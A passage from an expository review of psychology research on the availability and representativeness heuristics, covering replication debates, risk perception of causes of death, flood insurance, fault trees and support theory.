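Most studies in the meta-analysis were small. Without the largest studies, the standard conditions averaged 25 people per group, which gives a 45% chance of detecting an effect of the size Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated. Two much larger studies that repeated the assertiveness task have since been published. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack describes them in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), on the blog Replication Index.

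Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated the ease-of-recall experiment with about 1,325 people from a nationally representative sample, as part of a project that repeated 12 experiments. It was the only one of the 12 that failed to replicate. Groncki and colleagues (2021) ran the first preregistered replication, publishing their plan before collecting data from about 660 people. They found no significant effect either.

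These nonsignificant results don't rule out a small effect, but they make an effect of 0.19 very unlikely for assertiveness. The test statistics that Schimmack reports correspond to correlations of about 0.03 for Yeager and colleagues and 0.05 for Groncki and colleagues. Even if both were in the predicted direction, their 95% confidence intervals would reach only to about 0.09 and 0.12.

Weingarten and Hutchinson already included an unpublished version of the Yeager data. It had little influence on their average of 0.25, because their method gives large studies only somewhat more weight than small ones. When they weighted studies strictly by precision, the average fell to 0.14, and leaving out the Yeager data raised it to 0.24. Much of the disagreement about the size of the effect is over how heavily a few large studies should be weighted.

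Schimmack argued that they should count for more. He found that seven data points, each from fewer than ten people, strongly influenced the corrected estimates. Six came from a single dissertation on 198 children, which reported its results separately by age and topic. When he weighted the data by sample size, the PET estimate fell from about 0.10 to 0.01. He then collected a new set of 128 published studies, including some from after 2014, and took only the main test from each. The average was 0.34 before correction and within 0.02 of zero afterward.

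He concluded that there was no credible evidence for the effect, but his analysis doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He acknowledged that a few large samples strongly influence the weighted estimate. The main tests in published articles are also the results most likely to have been selected for significance, so the conclusion depends on the correction for that selection, and PET tends to underestimate effects.

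A newer analysis by Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), *Z-Curve Plot*, came to a different answer. They reanalyzed the 298 standard effects, averaging over several models of how results go missing. They found extreme publication bias. 45% of the results were significant, compared with an expected 18% if every result had been available, and they estimated that more than 500 results were missing. But they also found very strong evidence of an effect, with a corrected estimate of 0.17. They label this a standardized difference between groups, but the output in Bartoš (2025), *Z-Curve Publication Bias Diagnostics*, shows that it is a correlation, so it is close to Weingarten and Hutchinson's 0.19.

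The same output helps explain the disagreement. PET assumes that bias makes effects grow steadily with the standard error, whereas the best-fitting models in the new analysis assume that a result's chance of appearing depends on its significance and direction. In these models, results in the predicted direction that missed even marginal significance were about a quarter as likely to appear as significant ones, and results in the wrong direction were a tenth as likely. Their better fit is a reason to take 0.17 more seriously than Schimmack's earlier estimate of zero. But 0.17 is still an average over many kinds of judgment, and it comes from a literature in which most of the results may be missing.

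### A new test with brands

Preregistered experiments avoid the need for such corrections. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, ran two with 392 people in all. They used evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because they have seen it with pleasant or unpleasant things. In the first experiment, participants saw each of four invented brand logos with four positive and four negative words. They then recalled one or four of the positive words for two brands, and one or four of the negative words for the other two, rating each brand as they went. In the second, each brand appeared with six words that were all positive or all negative, and participants recalled one word or all six.

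The number of words requested changed how easy the task felt. On a seven-point scale of ease, the averages were 2.7 for one word and 1.6 for four in the first experiment, and 4.3 for one word and 1.9 for six in the second. These large differences had no significant effect on the brand ratings, which differed slightly in the predicted direction in the first experiment and hardly at all in the second.

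People who said that recall had felt easier did rate the brands more in line with the words. In the second experiment, this association was no longer significant once Ingendahl and colleagues controlled for how well people remembered the words. Those who found recall easy may have paid more attention, or people with a strong opinion of a brand may have inferred that the task had been easy. If a request changes felt ease, and felt ease is correlated with judgments for some other reason, the mediation analysis can show an indirect effect even when the request does not change judgments.

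Ingendahl and colleagues suggest one reason their results might not carry over to the original task. Participants knew they had seen only a limited number of words with each brand, so they may not have taken difficulty recalling words as a sign that few existed. Someone trying to recall their own assertive behavior has no such limit in mind.

### What this means for availability

Asking people for more examples reliably makes recall feel harder, but it is doubtful that this difficulty changes their judgments. For assertiveness, the two large studies suggest an effect close to zero. A small effect on other judgments is still possible, and Schimmack himself points to some candidates. In one set of studies, people who recalled a few low-priced products rated a store as cheaper than people who recalled many did. He suggests that ease may matter more there because people have no settled opinion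 of the store, whereas their views of their own personality are very stable. Nobody seems to have tested this idea in a large preregistered study.

The other evidence for availability does not depend on this task. Even if the feeling of ease has no influence, people could have misjudged the lists of names by counting the names they recalled and treating them as a fair sample.

If people judge frequency from the examples they recall, Tversky and Kahneman would have to give up their stronger claim, that people can judge it from a sense of how easy recall would be, without recalling anything. Their experiment with grids of letters showed that people have this sense when predicting their own performance, but it did not test whether they would also use it to judge how common something is in the world.

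## Vivid events, news coverage and the judgment of real risks

The best-known application of availability is to causes of death. News outlets cover homicides and tornadoes much more than diabetes, so deaths from homicide and tornadoes should come to mind more easily, and people should overestimate how common they are.

### Forty-one causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, saw 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they chose the cause they thought was more common and estimated how many times more common it was. They were generally right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined,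 yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. As a guide, the researchers told some of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the others that electrocution killed 1,000. To measure news coverage, the researchers counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975. The table gives some of the results for the motor vehicle group. The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very large answers.

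| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. This group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year. Estimates of how often letters and words occur showed the same pattern. The pattern need not involve availability, because random error in people's estimates can also produce it.

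The evidence for availability comes from a further bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve showing the typical estimate for a cause of death of any given frequency, then measured how far each estimate was from the curve. The estimate for homicide was about twice what the curve predicted, and the estimate for diabetes was about a third. People overestimated homicide only relative to other causes of similar frequency, since their average estimate was less than half the true number. But they thought homicide was more common than suicide, when it was 23% less common. The newspaper had reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides.

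Newspaper counts correlated at 0.59 with how far the estimates were from the curve, more strongly than any other measure the researchers tried. But personal experience predicted the estimates themselves better than newspaper counts did. Another 61 students said whether anyone they knew had died from each cause, and their answers correlated at 0.90 with the average estimates, compared with 0.56 for the newspaper counts. This is partly because deaths among acquaintances also followed the true frequencies fairly well.

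Warning people about the bias did not help in a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, who showed participants earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked for better ones. Some participants also read an explanation of how publicity and memorable events distort judgment. About 54% of their answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52% for people who had not read it.

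### Does the bias appear in other data?

Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones. Pachur (2024) did so in *The perception of dramatic risks*, using their data and two later datasets, one from 45 people in Germany and the other from 85 people in Switzerland. All three datasets included both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage.

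Pachur classified 22 of the causes as dramatic, including homicide, floods and cancer, and 17 as undramatic, including diabetes and stroke. He also had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was. He ranked the causes by true frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates. If a cause ranked higher in coverage than in true frequency, the media overrepresented it, and if it ranked higher in the estimates than in true frequency, people overestimated it.

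He weighed the evidence using Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing two statistical models. Here, a factor above 1 favors the model in which drama makes a difference, and a factor below 1 favors the model in which it does not.

| Dataset | Coverage, by category | Coverage, by rating | Estimates, by category | Estimates, by rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
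| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The media clearly overrepresented dramatic causes. People's estimates showed a similar bias only in the American data, and the three datasets together favor no bias in estimates by about five or seven to one. Dramatic causes ranked about 26 percentage points higher in coverage than undramatic causes of the same true rank, but only 3 points higher in people's estimates.

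Even the American result may be slightly inflated. Pachur based his categories partly on passages in which Lichtenstein and colleagues described the most overestimated causes as sensational and most of the underestimated ones as "quiet killers". That makes a bias easier to find in their data. The new ratings avoid this problem and gave a somewhat lower Bayes factor.

A weak bias is still possible. Pachur found eight more datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage. With all 11 combined, the Bayes factors were 0.40 and 0.67, which he considers inconclusive. In the analysis by rating, people slightly overestimated the more dramatic causes, and the 95% interval excluded zero. But this effect was less than a quarter of the corresponding effect for media coverage.

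The number of deaths people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. The Bayes factor for this link was about 120, after allowing for true frequency and media coverage. For a link with media coverage, it was 0.17, or about six to one against. Pachur calls the evidence against a link with coverage strong, but it is moderate on his own scale. Only the American data showed a link with coverage.

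The researchers measured media coverage by the deaths that the Swiss participants recalled from the media, but the participants' estimates did not follow those memories. Pachur infers that people discount examples from a source they consider unreliable, much as people in the surname experiments discounted fame. Discounting media examples would be sensible, because deaths in people's social circles matched the true ranking better than media coverage did in all three datasets. It would also be consistent with a version of the availability heuristic in which people judge by the examples that come to mind but don't count all of them. People would need another method for risks that nobody they know has experienced.

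However, nobody observed the discounting itself, and the analysis used averages across people. If some people overestimated homicide because they followed crime news and others underestimated it, the average could look unbiased. The German and Swiss researchers also analyzed individuals and reached similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that such errors canceled out. Errors can also be missed when estimates are compared by rank, since someone could double their estimate of tornado deaths without moving tornadoes past the next cause on the list. The results also don't show that news coverage has no effect on how much people worry.

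### Recalled deaths and feelings of dread

People might also judge a risk by how it makes them feel, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. This could produce many of the same errors as the availability heuristic, because frightening events are often memorable.

Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann compared the two explanations in the 2012 study that produced the Swiss data. Efendić (2021) reports in *How do People Judge Risk?* that they found recalled deaths predicted estimates of mortality better than feelings did. When people said how much money should go toward saving one person from each risk, both predicted their answers well. This makes sense if people care about how someone dies as well as how many die.

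These were correlations, so Efendić tried to change recall and feelings in an experiment. He asked 143 Americans to estimate yearly deaths from 11 risks. For each risk, they tried to recall either two or eight people from their social network who had died from it, and sometimes saw a disturbing picture, such as one of a car crash. The median estimate was 30,000 when they tried to recall eight people and 25,000 when they tried to recall two. The pictures had no significant effect.

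Judging by ease would have produced the opposite result, as in the assertiveness task, so this result fits the idea that people judge by the examples they recall. But participants could not recall a single death in about 63% of cases. They might have taken the larger number as a hint that such deaths are common, although Efendić found no significant effect among people who recalled none, and a hint should have affected them too. The experiment was also a poor test of the effect of feelings, because the pictures barely changed them. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average rating was 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without.

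### What people do after a striking event

Other researchers have studied how people behave after a disaster or a serious diagnosis. Such events are easy to recall, but they also frighten people and give them information about the risk, so a change in behavior does not by itself show that availability caused it.

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) studied flood insurance in the United States. In communities hit by a large flood between 1990 and 2007, the number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level the next year. The increase then shrank, and it was no longer detectable after nine years. Prices can't explain the rise, because the federal government sets them and does not raise them for a homeowner whose house has flooded.

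Buying insurance after a flood could be reasonable if the flood teaches people that the risk is higher than they thought. Gallagher tested this with a Bayesian model in which people estimate the yearly chance of a flood as:

(floods observed + α) / (years observed + α + β)

Here α and β represent what people believed at the start. Ignoring those beliefs, someone who knows of five floods in the past 50 years puts the yearly chance of a flood at 10%, and another flood the next year raises that estimate only to 6/51, or about 12%. Someone who knows of one flood in the past 10 years also starts at 10%, but another flood raises their estimate to 2/11, or about 18%, and each dry year after that lowers it faster than it lowers the first person's.

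Gallagher found that insurance rose too sharply and fell too quickly for people who knew the full 50-year record. A model that gave older floods less weight fit better. This could mean that recent floods come to mind more easily, that people forget old floods, or that newcomers never knew about them. When Gallagher assumed that residents counted only floods since they had moved in, and used the typical migration rate, the model could match the data without any forgetting. The evidence that migration is the cause is mixed, because the increase in insurance faded faster in growing communities but was no larger in counties with more newcomers.

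Flood insurance take-up also rose in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with a flooded community, by about a third as much as in the flooded community. The rise was no larger when the flood had hit the county whose flood history was most like their own, although that flood should have been the most informative. This looks more like availability or fear than careful learning, though few homeowners probably know which counties have similar histories.

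There is also evidence that people learn. In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) studied insurance after a storm that caused widespread flooding. The increase in insurance disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it, possibly because people inside already knew they were at risk, while people outside had just found out. But insurance is entirely voluntary only outside the zone, so the rules may also explain some of the difference.

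Physicians see many patients, so they should learn less from one event than homeowners do. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at 104 hospitals for American veterans. The 7,370 physicians tested 9% of these patients for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, their testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The patients did not appear to differ from those the physician had seen before. Physicians did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing an embolism, or test more for embolism after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so the increase was not part of a general rise in testing.

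Ly found no significant increase in any of the five ten-day periods that followed. This is evidence against learning as the explanation, since physicians who had learned that embolism is more common than they thought should keep testing more. But the rise may have lasted longer than these results suggest. Over the full 60 days, testing averaged 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before. If the whole increase had come in the first ten days, the average increase would have been only about 0.23 points, although Ly measured the ten-day and 60-day increases against different baselines. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, because patients can't sue these physicians for malpractice, but fear of missing the next case is harder to rule out. Ly also could not tell whether the extra tests were unnecessary or whether physicians had been testing too little before.

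Dread is the leading explanation for how Americans changed their travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) argued that people especially fear unlikely events with severe consequences. Americans flew less after the attacks, and he calculated that in the following three months, more people died on the road because they avoided flying than had died as passengers on the four planes. Estimates of the extra road deaths in those months range from 353 to 1,018, depending on the number of deaths expected without the attacks. Medical Xpress (2012) puts the figure for the whole year at about 1,600.

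A critique with the same main title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, objected that national totals can't show that the people who stopped flying were the ones who drove more. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, later found that the rise in deaths varied widely by region, and that regional differences in how much driving increased best explained the variation. This strengthens the link between driving and deaths but doesn't show why people drove more. Driving habits in Spain did not change in the same way after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, so fear of an attack does not always lead people to drive more.

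None of these figures measures how likely people thought another attack was. Someone might have avoided flying because hijackings came to mind easily and seemed likely, or because they dreaded dying in one even if they thought it very unlikely. It was also reasonable to think flying had become somewhat riskier, since nobody knew whether more attacks would follow. But for those who drove instead, the relevant question was whether flying had become more dangerous than driving.

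### Availability cascades

Public alarm about a danger can also produce more alarm, a process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade in 1999. A striking incident makes a danger easier to imagine, so people talk about it and reporters cover it more. This brings the danger to mind for others, who may also take the amount of concern as evidence that it is real. Some people who have doubts keep quiet or join in to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or politicians who gain from the alarm and help spread it.

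Their examples include the panic over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. In their view, public pressure led to expensive government action against dangers that turned out to be greatly exaggerated. These histories show how a cascade could work, but not how often cascades happen. A test of the theory would also need to include alarms that proved justified and incidents that never caused widespread alarm. It would have to measure people's private beliefs too, because the theory holds that some people support action without believing in the danger.

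Fear of poisoned Halloween candy is a clearer case of alarm about a small danger. In a 1985 American poll, 60% of parents feared that tampered candy would injure or kill their children. The sociologist Joel Best searched newspapers from 1958 onward and found fewer than 90 possible cases of tampering. Authorities first blamed strangers for five children's deaths, but investigations did not support this in any of them. However, the poll measured fear, and parents can fear something they think is unlikely.

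The difference matters for policy. Kuran and Sunstein want governments to set priorities by expert measures of risk, so that cascades don't divert money from greater dangers. Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1978 study of causes of death, gives more weight to what the public cares about. Lightning kills far more people than sharks do, but people who think being killed by a shark is worse can want to spend more on preventing each shark death without misjudging how many there are.

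## Possibilities that are imagined, listed or left out

People often judge the likelihood of events that are unique or have never happened. Unlike with deaths, floods or blood clots, they have no past cases of the event itself to count. In the last part of their 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman extended availability to these events. They suggested that to judge how likely a particular couple is to divorce, people either recall similar couples or try to construct a scenario, a story that leads from the present situation to a divorce. Divorce seems likely if they think of one or more convincing stories, and very unlikely or even impossible if they can't think of any.

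Tversky and Kahneman expected people to make several errors when they judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. People tend to imagine simple scenarios, in which one or two obvious things change and everything else stays the same. Chess players find their own plans easier to imagine than their opponent's, so they may expect the opponent to show less initiative than they do. Someone who has thought of one convincing story may struggle to think of others, especially ones that end differently. A film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while.

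The paper reports no experiments on these speculations. Researchers usually can't check whether an estimate for a unique event is too high. But they can change how easily people imagine the event, or how a question describes it, and see whether the estimate changes when it shouldn't.

Kahneman and Tversky later described a related process, the simulation heuristic, in a 1979 lecture that they published in 1982. It concerns how easily people can imagine a situation turning out differently, often by mentally undoing something that has already happened. In their best-known example, two men arrive at the airport half an hour late after sitting in the same traffic jam. One man's flight left on time, while the other's was delayed and left five minutes ago. People tend to think the second man will be more upset, because they can easily imagine him arriving five minutes earlier. Both men expected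 to miss their flights, so their expectations don't explain the difference. Unlike the 1973 proposal, which is about how likely a future event seems, the simulation heuristic also covers regret and other reactions to what might have been.

### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. But imagining a good season had no such effect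 on predictions of the team's record.

Earlier studies had found that people think an event is more likely after explaining why it might happen, perhaps because an explanation supplies causes. Carroll asked some students to explain the imagined outcome as well, but explaining it made no difference, which fits the idea that imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. It is harder to explain this way why imagining a good season had no effect on the predicted season record, because a good season that is easier to imagine should also make a good record seem more likely. The students may also have taken the request to imagine an outcome as a hint that it was likely.

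Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe to it later. The subscriptions are weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more probable, since imagining the benefits of a service may simply make people want it.

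### What people miss when it is not on the list

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system can fail. It starts with the failure and branches into possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the results of a 1978 experiment by the same researchers, which tested whether people notice when large branches are missing. They showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how many of every 100 such failures were due to each cause. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing.

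Deleting branches doesn't make cars more reliable, so the estimate for "all other problems" should rise by the amount that people who saw the full tree assigned to the missing branches. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | Estimate for "all other problems" | Estimate for the same causes from people who saw the full tree |
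| --- | --- | --- |
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief gave it only 6.2 points more, although those who saw these branches gave them a total of 39%. They assigned most of the difference to the causes still listed, and the estimate for the battery, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of all kinds were less common.

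Among mechanics, "all other problems" absorbed about 41% of the missing probability, compared with 16% among students who saw the same shortened tree. This gap is larger than Slovic and colleagues imply when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

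It is also unclear how much of the error comes from availability. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust the list to include whatever matters (credibility). The instructions in the original study encouraged this trust by describing the listed causes as "major deficiencies". Students could sensibly infer that anything missing was minor, even though they were also told that the list was probably incomplete. That inference is less reasonable for mechanics, who know how often ignition systems fail.

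### Support theory

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has a certain amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The support may come from data, or from an impression based on availability or representativeness. If exactly one of A and B is true, then:

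P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that naming the parts of an event generally raises its support or leaves it unchanged. "Homicide" should have no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". That longer description should have no more support than the combined support of its two parts when people consider them separately.

Suppose a student majors in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and the evidence gives each subject a support of 1. Someone who fully considers all four would compare 1 with 3 and give economics a probability of 25%. But if the question offers only economics and "not economics", and people find only half of the support for the other three subjects, "not economics" has a support of 1.5. The estimate for economics is then 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. The same reasoning gives 40% for each of the other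 subjects, so the four estimates add up to 160%. The estimates for economics and "not economics" still add up to 100%, because "not economics" gets 60%. Naming the other three subjects should bring the estimate for economics back down toward 25%.

In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) asked 115 people how likely each of these four majors was for a student, given one course the student had taken. For 108 of them, the four estimates added up to more than 100% on average. The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilization, which seem relevant to all four majors, than for French literature and modern physics. By the rules of probability, a course can't make all four majors more likely at once. The formula alone doesn't explain the higher totals, because doubling every support value leaves the fractions unchanged. Koehler and colleagues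 therefore also assumed that the more support people find for the major in question, the less thoroughly they consider the others.

Doctors make similar errors. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors a description of a young woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses, and gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. They gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors who saw the short list.

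The longer list may have reminded some doctors of diagnoses they had overlooked. In another experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man in the hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for leaving but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%. Forgetting can't easily explain this total, because physicians know that a patient might live for five years. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people also give a possibility more weight when the question draws attention to it.

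Another possible explanation is that people simply overestimate whatever a question asks about, perhaps because they take the question as a hint. If so, estimates for two opposite outcomes should also add up to more than 100%. But when 149 medical students estimated either the probability that a patient would survive his hospital stay or the probability that he would die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%. These add up to 99%, almost exactly the 100% that support theory predicts.

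### When naming examples lowers the estimate

Later experiments contradicted part of the theory. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical examples of an event did not change its estimated probability, and naming atypical examples lowered it. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

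Sloman and colleagues suggested that people interpret both descriptions too narrowly. "A disease" makes them think of typical fatal diseases, while the longer description makes them think mainly of the diseases it names. If these seem less likely to kill someone than the typical ones, the estimate falls. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, offer a different explanation. In six studies, they found that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They argue that a longer description is harder to process and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

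Separating two kinds of judgment makes these results easier to reconcile with the earlier ones. Sloman and colleagues named some parts of an event and then asked for a single estimate of the whole. The physicians estimated the parts separately, and the researchers added up the answers. Separate estimates often add up to too much, although Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which they add up to less than 100%. Naming parts within one question can raise or lower the answer.

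In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that people gave higher probability estimates when a description named diverse examples than when it named similar ones. One question asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The experiments involved 1,115 people in all. In a preregistered experiment with 494 people, the average estimates were equivalent to about 66% for diverse examples and 61% for similar ones.

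Hadjichristidis and colleagues expected diverse examples to remind people of more kinds of cases. People who saw diverse examples listed cases from slightly more categories, 3.0 on average compared with 2.8, but this did not account for their higher estimates. Ease of recall hardly differed between the groups and did not account for the higher estimates either. The effect also appeared in a lottery with 100 tickets, in which one person held every ticket above number 50. People thought this person was more likely to win with "57, 74, 89 or any other of their tickets" than with "70, 72, 74 or any other". The chance of winning is 50% in both cases, and people can work it out without searching their memory.

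### Catastrophes that have never happened

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, suggests that the availability heuristic may lead people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. He bases this mainly on research about floods. In 1962, the geographer Robert Kates described people on floodplains as "prisoners of their experience", who treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees make floods less frequent but so much more damaging that the average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people who have experienced only small hazards don't imagine large ones.

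These are observations of how people live with floods, not experiments on what they can remember or imagine. Damage may rise after a dam is built because people feel too safe, or because land that floods less often is more worth building on. None of this research included questions about extinction, so applying it to extinction is conjecture, and Yudkowsky says only that people "may tend" to underestimate the risk.

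Availability could also make people overestimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people judge an unprecedented event by the scenarios they can imagine, and a frightening film can supply one. Slovic and colleagues give the example of early research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers warned the public of a remote risk that new organisms might escape, and soon regretted it because the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity. Yudkowsky himself warns that a detailed story can make a particular disaster seem more likely than it is. Whether people underestimate a catastrophe may therefore depend more on how easily they can picture it than on whether it has happened before.

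The fault-tree experiments suggest another reason people might underestimate the risk of extinction. People give too little weight to causes missing from the list in front of them, and extinction could happen in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of. Experts can miss causes too. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core.

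But the experiments with cars compared one group's estimates with another's, not with records of why cars failed to start. They show that at least one group was wrong, but not that the higher estimate for the missing causes was right. Repair records could settle that question. No comparable record exists for human extinction, so even if people's estimates clearly rise when they see a longer list of dangers, that would not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

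## Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance

According to Kahneman and Tversky, people can also judge how likely something is by how well it fits both the population it comes from and the process that produced it. They can do this without recalling or imagining a single case.

Their birth-order problem illustrates both kinds of fit. They asked people to imagine that a survey of all six-child families in a city found 72 with the birth order GBGBBG (G for girl, B for boy), and to estimate how many had the order BGBBBB. If boys and girls are equally likely, every exact order has a 1 in 64 chance, so the best estimate is also 72. But 75 of 92 people gave a lower number, presumably because five boys and one girl do not resemble a population that is half female. People also thought BBBGGG was less common than GBBGBG. Both orders have three boys and three girls, but BBBGGG looks too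 tidy to be chance.

Resemblance may explain few of these answers. Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022), in *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, gave the problem to 388 students, swapping the two orders for half of them. In the original version, 72% thought the less representative order was less common. In the swapped version, which gave 72 as the number for that order and asked about the other one, only 17% thought the less representative order was less common, and 57% thought it was more common. Swapping the orders doesn't change how well either resembles the population. The students seem to have assumed that people use the more common thing as the point of comparison. Likewise, when they were told that a collection had 72 red marbles, 68% guessed that it had fewer blue ones.

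The assumption is sensible because people do talk this way. In another experiment, 92% of students who learned that GBGBBG was the common order chose to mention it first, compared with 14% of those who learned it was the uncommon one. Resemblance still had a small effect. In the swapped version of a second experiment, 21% thought the order mentioned first was less common, compared with 7% in the matching version with marbles.

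### Four kinds of representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, later distinguished four relations that the term covers.

| Relation | Example | What people mainly go by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value and a distribution | A middling income is representative of college professors | How common the value seems |
| An instance and a category | A robin is a more representative bird than a chicken | Similarity |
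| A sample and a population | The people of Illinois are more representative of Americans than the people of Florida | Similarity, including how varied the sample is |
| An effect and a cause | A high fever is representative of pneumonia | Beliefs about what causes what, or what goes with what |

One man of average height, weight, age and income represents American men well, but a hundred such men don't, because a representative sample must also reflect how much men differ from one another.

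Tversky and Kahneman also set three conditions for using representativeness to explain a judgment of probability. People must be able to judge representativeness, they must not base that judgment on how probable or frequent something seems, and representativeness must follow different rules from probability. The second condition rules out the first row of the table. If an income seems representative because it seems common, it is circular to say that it seems common because it is representative. The fever example can have the same problem. The heuristic explains more when the more representative case is not the more frequent one. For example, chickens are more numerous than robins, but people consider robins more typical birds.

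The third requirement is easier to meet. A weight of exactly 197.25 pounds is more representative of a middle-aged man than a weight under 135 pounds, but it is much less likely, because very few men weigh exactly that much.

### Tom W.

The best-known test of whether people judge probability by similarity is in Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper on prediction. They used three groups. The first, of 69 people, estimated the percentage of first-year US graduate students in each of nine fields. The second, of 65 people, read a description of a student called Tom W. and ranked the fields by how similar he was to a typical student in each. Tom was intelligent but not very creative, liked order, wrote dull prose with occasional corny puns and science-fiction touches, and had little sympathy for other people.

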